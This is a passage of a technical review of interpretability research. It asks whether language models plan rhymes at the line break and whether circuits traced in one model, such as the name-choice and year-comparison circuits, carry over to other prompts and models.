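| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the ten models not shown, the figure for the line break was at most 7%.

Patching one layer at a time showed that Gemma-3-27B moves information about the rhyme from the line's last word to the line break. In early layers, replacing the last word's activations changed the rhyme and replacing the line break's did not. Around layer 30 this reversed, because the line break already held the information that later tokens would use. The effect at the line break peaked at 63% in layer 33.

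Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which attend from the line break to the last word, account for most of this transfer. Ma and Rui changed only what these heads received from the last word, then passed on the result at the line break. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, about 90% of the peak effect. Patching five random heads had no effect, and neither did patching MLPs at the line break.

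The rates are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. But Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering vectors for ten rhymes and many more prompts. Steering Gemma-3-27B at the line break succeeded 85 to 95% of the time between layers 30 and 40, but steering still failed in the largest Qwen and Llama models.

Gemma-3-27B may nevertheless plan less than Haiku. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so their results don't show that the model represented a particular word in advance. Since the transfer depends on attention heads and not on MLPs, the heads may only copy the sound of the first rhyme to the line break. In Haiku, the line break also had features for candidate words.

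The probing results differ from the patching results. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the last word of the second line, which came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guesses based on word frequency. At the line break of a couplet they did much better, and they also beat probes trained one token later. This advantage was clear at every size of Gemma-3, rising from 0.11 for the smallest model to 0.38 for the largest. In the Qwen-3 and Llama-3 families, it was clear for the largest model but not for those with up to 8 billion parameters. So the largest model in each family has the information at the line break, but only one of the three uses it there to choose the rhyme.

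### What steering the line break does in small models

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested the line break in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using transcoder features as in the Haiku experiment. In Gemma 2 2B, the study injected a feature for "around" at the line break before the last line of a short poem. The line then began with "around" in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme stayed the same. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymed with "about". Across 36 runs on three of the models, totaling 8,640 lines, the injected word almost always appeared at the start of the line if it appeared at all.

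Jacopin chose features because they directly promote a particular word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found Haiku's features by tracing back from a rhyme the model had written. Features chosen for directly promoting a word would probably affect the next word wherever someone activates them, and researchers who look only for such features could miss a plan that takes another form.

To avoid this problem, Jacopin also replaced the whole activation at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, at every layer, with the activation from a poem whose previous line ended in a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%. The copied activations differed from the originals, so the line break contained some information about the previous word, but the model made little or no use of it for the rhyme.

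These results correct the claim in Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026) that the Haiku finding held in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to a note added in July, the intervention worked at the last token before the rhyming word, not at the line break. Intervening there may change the word without involving any plan.

### Fetching the rhyme near the end of the line

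If most models don't move the rhyme to the line break, they must get it from the first line later. Hanna and Ameisen traced how this happens in Qwen-3. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of its couplets, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". They built attribution graphs for up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In one, the model followed the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed," with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

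The larger models show little sign of a plan when they begin the second line. About halfway through the line in this example, features appear that indicate the line will soon end. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, where other features mark a line ending. Attention then copies the rhyme features into the second line, where they stay active until the model writes "laid". Qwen-3 represents a rhyme like this with one set of features for the vowel and another for the final consonant.

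To test whether the rhyme features affect the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen reversed them at the end of the first line and injected the rhyme features of another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if a matching vowel counted as a rhyme. This effect is substantial because these models often fail to rhyme anyway. The result meets the researchers' condition for forward planning, but a model that stores a sound and looks it up when it needs a word would also meet that condition.

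Maar and colleagues found something similar in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, although they describe it as planning. Throughout the second line, two attention heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break. But the heads make a significant difference to the next word only at some positions, usually towards the end of the second line.

The researchers examined four couplets at points where steering strongly affected the next word. They set the outputs of these two heads to what they would have been under steering, without steering the rest of the model. This recovered 59 to 93% of the steering effect. In one couplet, the second line began "And stood for years, enduring". It originally ended with "every trick", to rhyme with "brick", but under steering it ended with "sun and rain". Steering therefore changed more than the last word, though this doesn't show that the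 rhyme had influenced "And stood for years".

The two descriptions of these models are therefore more similar than they seem. In both Qwen-3 and Gemma 2 9B, attention brings in information from the end of the first line at the point when it is used. Whether this counts as planning depends on how many of the words before the rhyme it affects, and whether those words make it easier to end the line with a rhyme.

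### Scoring whether a line leads up to its rhyme

Showing backward planning takes more than a change in the middle of a line, because the new words may suit the old rhyme just as well. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line's words favor its rhyme by taking second lines that a model had written, removing the first line and the last word, and having the model supply the last word again without any sign that the text was part of a rhyme. For example, if the model tends to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick", the line itself makes that rhyme more likely.

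In every model, the original rhyme family appeared more often than expected by chance, a rate the researchers estimated from how often the other families appeared. Lines written under steering led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. These results are the main evidence for the claim that even models with 1 billion parameters plan backwards.

Hanna and Ameisen used a harder test. They had the model write two versions of the second line, one normally and one while they steered it towards a new rhyme. They then removed the last word of each version, kept the first line, and steered the model towards the new rhyme again as it completed each version. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme while writing the steered version, it should have reached that rhyme more often when completing that version than when completing the normal one. The success rates were about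 the same.

When the researchers also ran the test without steering, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original version, and nearly 60% of the time even after the steered version. The first figure is inflated because the researchers had selected couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly, so it may not show that the original line was better suited to its rhyme.

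Neither test settles whether the model plans its rhymes. Maar and colleagues' score could be above chance because the two lines share a subject. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to lead to a second line about darkness, which might end in "light" even if the model had not planned a rhyme. Their steering vectors could carry the same associations. Hanna and Ameisen chose features that respond to sounds in many different words, so their intervention should introduce fewer associations with the subject.

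On the other hand, their test could miss weak preparation. Their method found only some of the rhyme features, and the steering failed more often than it succeeded. The model could also still use the injected rhyme at the end of the first line, so the wording of the second line may have mattered less than usual. Maar and colleagues' test removed the first line, so the model had only the second line to use, and even a small influence from its wording can show.

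Some of Hanna and Ameisen's own results suggest that models prepare for a word shortly before writing it. In a small minority of Qwen-3 14B's couplets, they found features for a particular rhyming word that were active before the model wrote it. One such feature promoted "night" before the model wrote "in the night". They also activated such features while models continued 100 simple stories, then checked whether the text contained the word, made sense and had changed to fit the word.

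The models often produced the word, and when the continuation was also coherent, larger models more often built a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". But few continuations passed all three checks, and the results depended heavily on the steering strength. Hanna and Ameisen see these features as a possible early form of planning that covers short phrases but not whole lines.

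### What the studies still disagree about

The three studies largely agree on where the rhyme information is located. Both studies that intervened separately at the line break found a strong effect in Gemma 3 27B and little or none in the Qwen and Llama models. The effect reported in Gemma 2 9B doesn't contradict Ma and Rui's results, because they didn't test that model. Ma and Rui also didn't measure whether the words in a line lead up to its rhyme, so their negative results for Qwen and Llama don't conflict with Maar and colleagues' claim that those models plan backwards from the last word.

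Studies disagree about how much the rhyme shapes the line in models such as Qwen-3. Maar and colleagues' score is above chance at every size, while Hanna and Ameisen find only a slight trend toward preparation among the larger models, and no clear preparation even at 14 billion parameters. Both could be right if Qwen-3 plans only the last few words of the line. Applying both scores to the same lines would help settle this, especially with first lines like Ma and Rui's, whose endings differ in sound but hardly in meaning. If lines written after "fright" still led to "night" more often than lines written after "fear", the subject of the lines would be a less likely explanation for the difference.

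It is also unclear why Gemma-3-27B uses the line break and most other models don't. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and Gemma 2 9B much smaller. The tokeniser is another possibility, since Gemma gives the comma and the line break separate tokens while Qwen and Llama combine them. But the smaller Gemma-3 models split the text the same way and don't use the line break for the rhyme.

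### A head that matches rhymes

An attention head in Haiku also uses rhyme information at a line break. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes this "fuzzy poetry induction head", which works like an ordinary induction head but matches sounds instead of identical tokens. In the paper's example, "dream" ends one line and "gleam" comes later, and the head attends from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream".

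QK attributions show that the head matches a query-side feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break from that position. So after the model has written "gleam", the head promotes starting a new line.

The head acts only once the rhyming word is there, so it doesn't choose the rhyme. To retrieve the rhyme late, a head would have to attend back to the earlier line before the last word is written and copy the sound, as the two heads in Gemma 2 9B seem to do. To identify this kind of retrieval, researchers need to know when the head attends from the end of one line to the end of another and what it copies, as well as that it does so.

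The head also suggests why probes can find a rhyme at a line break even where patching has no effect on the rhyme. In Haiku, the line break holds the sound of the preceding word, and this head can use that sound to help end a later line. If Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B have similar heads, their line breaks would contain rhyme information that isn't used to choose the next rhyme. Luger and colleagues inferred the head's role from attributions on an example and did not report switching the head off. To test the idea in the open models, researchers could patch the line break and measure both where the next line ends and which word it ends with.

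## Whether a traced mechanism holds in other prompts and models

Researchers found how much models differ in their use of the line break by running the same rhyming experiment on many of them. Most of the other mechanisms described so far have been studied in only one or two models and on a narrow range of prompts, so they may vary just as much.

"Does the same thing", said of another model, can mean that it shows the same behaviour, uses the same algorithm or uses the same components. Systems can behave the same way but use different algorithms. For example, Haiku and a schoolchild both get 95 for 36+59, but by different methods. Two models can also share an algorithm but use different components, because the same step may end up in different attention heads in different training runs.

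### What a claim should predict

If researchers claim that certain heads choose a name, showing that the model gets worse without those heads is weak support. Several further tests are more demanding:

- The model should behave as the claim predicts on prompts that played no part in finding the heads.
- Changing the heads should produce a specific new answer, as when "Austin" became "Sacramento".
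- Changing the same number of random heads in the same layers should have much less effect.
- If the claim is a general one, the experiment should also work in another model.

Disabling a group of components can affect a model's answers more than disabling random ones, even when the group has nothing to do with the content of the question. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for two-option questions about capitals. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions. But giving the neurons the values they had on other capital questions changed almost nothing, even when the right option there had a different letter. Their values were nearly constant, so the model needed them but apparently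 didn't use them to tell one capital from another.

### Choosing between two names

Two studies of GPT-2 Small set the pattern for much of this work. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, it preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The proposed mechanism discards the repeated name:

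1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" or the token after it, and signal that the name is a repeat.
2. Inhibition heads carry this signal to the last token, where it reduces attention to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it.

The full circuit has 26 heads. With the output of all other heads replaced by averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference between the names. But removing all the name movers barely reduced the model's performance, because backup heads compensated. Removing certain other sets of heads, found by a targeted search, affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit is incomplete.

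If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of wrong choices rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. The share was 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John instead, so the added length did not cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

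### Choosing a later year

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. They scored the model by

Σ_{y>32} p(y) − Σ_{y≤32} p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of the ending y. The average score was 81.7%. According to their analysis, attention heads carry the start year to the last token, and MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years.

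Researchers tested the circuit by replacing all activations outside it with activations from a sentence whose start year ended in 01. The model kept 89.5% of its score. When they instead replaced the activations inside the circuit, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model now favoured years that were too early.

They then tried new prompts, with YY standing for the two digits that varied:

| Prompt | Result |
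|---|---|
| "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | The original circuit recovers 98.8% of performance |
| A price that "ranges from $17YY to $17" | It recovers 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | It recovers 67.8%, or 90.3% with one more MLP and two more heads |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | The model repeats YY, using other components |
| "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | The model wrongly gives a later year, using the same circuit |

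The error in the last case makes sense if the circuit responds to a pair of dates regardless of their order. The circuit therefore applies to prompts beyond its original template, but it doesn't compare numbers in general.

### The same tasks in three larger models

In June 2026, Xu tested both tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion on each token. Xu also tested continuing an ordered list and recalling which of two people lives in which city. Xu selected heads by where they attend. Name movers, for example, attend from the last token to the correct name more than to the repeated one. Xu then replaced the selected heads' outputs with averages. For the task-specific groups, Xu compared the effect with that of doing the same to ten random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads from the same layers.

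The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average for the random heads in brackets:

| Task and heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: name movers | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Names: inhibition heads | −33 (−4.4) | −32 (−6.6) | +1 (−10.6) |
| Names: previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Lists: heads chosen as successor heads | −38 (−21.0) | −81 (−57.5) | −2 (−21.3) |

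On the name task, a different group of heads mattered most in each model. On lists, the OLMo result is not decisive because all five selected heads were in the first layer, and the control showed that removing almost any five heads there does great damage. In OLMoE, removing the apparent successor heads had little effect, while removing the previous-token heads caused a 58-point drop.

A single random draw would have been misleading for OLMo's inhibition heads. Xu's first draw raised accuracy by 5 points, but the ten draws lowered it by 6.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3.

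Some heads had the expected attention pattern, but the model did better without them. The gain from removing Pythia's name movers is only about one standard deviation from the random average. The effect is much clearer in the city task, where removing five heads that attended to the right city raised Pythia's accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Removing any one of the five alone also helped. Four of them attended mainly to the first token of the text and only secondarily to the city.

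With all its heads intact, OLMoE already preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts. Its accuracy was only 58.6% because it often ranked function words or punctuation above both names. The 26-point gain from removing the previous-token heads must therefore have come mostly from fewer of these errors, not from better choices between the names. Accuracy can also hide an effect. Removing the inhibition heads left OLMoE's accuracy about the same but cut the right name's lead from 3.95 logits to 0.95.

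Xu concludes that the procedure carries over to new models but the specific circuits don't. The results are good evidence that models differ in which heads do the most damage when removed, but weaker evidence that they use different algorithms. GPT-2's circuit combines previous-token heads, inhibition heads and name movers in one process, so three models could share that process and differ only in which part has backups. In Pythia, removing the name movers and inhibition heads together caused a 53-point drop and made the model rate the wrong name as more likely. The drop was larger than from removing the inhibition heads alone, even though removing the name movers alone had seemed to help.

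The study also leaves out the MLPs, which performed most of the year comparison in GPT-2. The three models differ in training data or architecture, and Xu tested one trained copy of each, so another training run might give a different ranking. OLMoE relied most on previous-token heads in three of the four tasks. Xu suggests this may be typical of models that activate only some of their parameters, but OLMoE was the only such model tested.

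### Why GPT-2 Small failed the name task

Xu reports that "GPT-2 124M", which is the same size as GPT-2 Small, can't do the name task. It ranked the right name first on 13% of prompts and preferred it to the wrong name on 57%. Wang and colleagues found a preference for the right name on 99.3% of prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 Small.

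The choice of measure explains part of this, because a model can prefer "Mary" to "John" while ranking some other word first. But it can't explain the gap between 57% and 99.3%. The wording probably doesn't explain it either, since Xu's template closely matches Wang and colleagues' example.

Tokenization may have caused the problem. Xu's template, as printed, ends with a space, whereas GPT-2 normally treats the space as part of the next token, " Mary". Xu checked that each name was a single token in the three larger models but did not check this for GPT-2. However, a stray space should have lowered the larger models' scores too, and two of them scored about 90%.

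Xu's "GPT-2 124M" might also be a different model with the same design as GPT-2, trained from scratch, since Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), includes training on FineWeb, a dataset much newer than GPT-2. Running OpenAI's original weights on both sets of prompts would test this guess. The answer affects Xu's suggestion that the task becomes solvable at around 1 billion parameters, but not the comparison of the three larger models.

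### Recovering the year circuit with an attribution graph

Researchers already knew a good deal about the year circuit, so it could be used to test attribution graphs. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small and built a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

Many of the most influential features promoted larger numbers, and in ordinary text they were active just before later dates. But the mechanism was less tidy than the original one. The feature that contributed most to "18" mainly promoted numbers above 60, whatever the start year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another affected the output only when the start year was 11, which looks more like a stored case than a comparison. A third promoted small numbers. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd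 start years, and in ordinary text it was active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

The graph could still be right despite these mismatches. Hanna and colleagues had found that ten neurons together roughly compare years but no single neuron does, and Goodfire examined its features one at a time. Goodfire also selected the features using a single prompt, so it would have missed features specific to other years. It used the graph to find relevant features without the laborious patching of the original study, but its evidence covers only what activates them and which years they promote. Changing the features and checking whether the answer changes would be a stronger test.

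### Testing labels with varied prompts

Researchers can also test the label on a group of features with new prompts. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026; first released in November 2025) describes a way to do this. For the Dallas graph in Gemma-2-2B, a language model writes a few prompts that rearrange the same concepts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". One feature was active at "is" in the original prompt. On the new prompts it was active at "is", "the" and "as", most strongly just before "capital", which suggests that it promotes "capital" rather than detecting the word "is". Fixed rules turn such patterns into labels and group the features that share one.

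To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features labelled for one item and strengthened those labelled for another. The random sets had the same number of features in each layer:

| Question | Swaps | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book containing a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0% |
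| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

In three of the four subjects, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, so they would have scored higher in an experiment that measured only suppression. Unlike the random features, the labelled ones produced the intended new answer.

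The success rates are somewhat generous, because a swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked at any of several strengths. For the random control, there were three sets to choose from. Some groups also promote the answer directly, so the results support the labels more than the two-step route. The results also come from one model.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

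Even within one model, a circuit that reproduces a behaviour may not be the only one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could do the name task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised overlap with circuits they had already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections found in either circuit. Twenty circuits had only 11 connections in common.

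Chen and colleagues argue that the model has many such mechanisms active at once in normal use, but their smallest circuit gives a reason to doubt this. It has three connections, from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output, and it was right 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found that head 10.7 lowers the score of names it attends to and normally works against the right answer. In the small circuit, nothing reaches the part of the head that sets its attention, so it should attend equally to every token. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method the full model probably doesn't rely on.

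The scoring also makes alternative circuits easier to find, since a circuit only has to rank one name above the other. With another search method, circuits overlapped by at least 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution, but by as little as 6.4% when they had to match only the answer.

Circuits with different connections may also carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits that continue a repeated sequence in five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits looked specialised for different token frequencies, but they worked about as well on one another's inputs. Swapping internal representations between frequencies also left the computation intact. The same tests can find distinct mechanisms, since they detected a difference in small models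 that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules.

Yavuz tested how many neurons in a group are needed to change a model's answer. When asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered "Scar". Yavuz then copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character, and the answer became "Simba". Tests of all 4,096 subsets of these neurons showed that four to eight were enough, depending on the model. Across similar questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the model's preference between the two answers in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. The groups still worked when the same question was reworded, but they had little effect on other questions.

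Circuits for different tasks can also overlap too much to explain a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. With one common search method, removing the heads and MLPs identified for a different task hurt a model's performance on a task almost as much as removing those identified for that task. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but few of the same neurons appeared from one example to the next. Circuits that two search methods found for the same task also overlapped less than circuits that one method found for two tasks. A difference between two published circuits may therefore come from the search method rather than the models.

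### Recognising the same algorithm in another model

Lists of components are a poor guide to whether two models share an algorithm, so researchers need another way to tell. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field lacks a coherent account of when mechanisms should carry over, or even of what makes two circuits the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to estimate whether two models share an interpretation without first identifying that interpretation.

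Simple operations seem to carry over better than combinations of them. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu found a small group of necessary induction heads in every model tested, although which heads these were differed between training runs of one small model. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that similar algorithms recur across model sizes and stages of training, while the components that carry them out vary.

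Counting towards a limit is one of the better candidates for an algorithm shared by models from two companies. But researchers replaced the current count in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the target length in Llama-3.1-70B, so they tested a different side of the comparison between count and target in each model.
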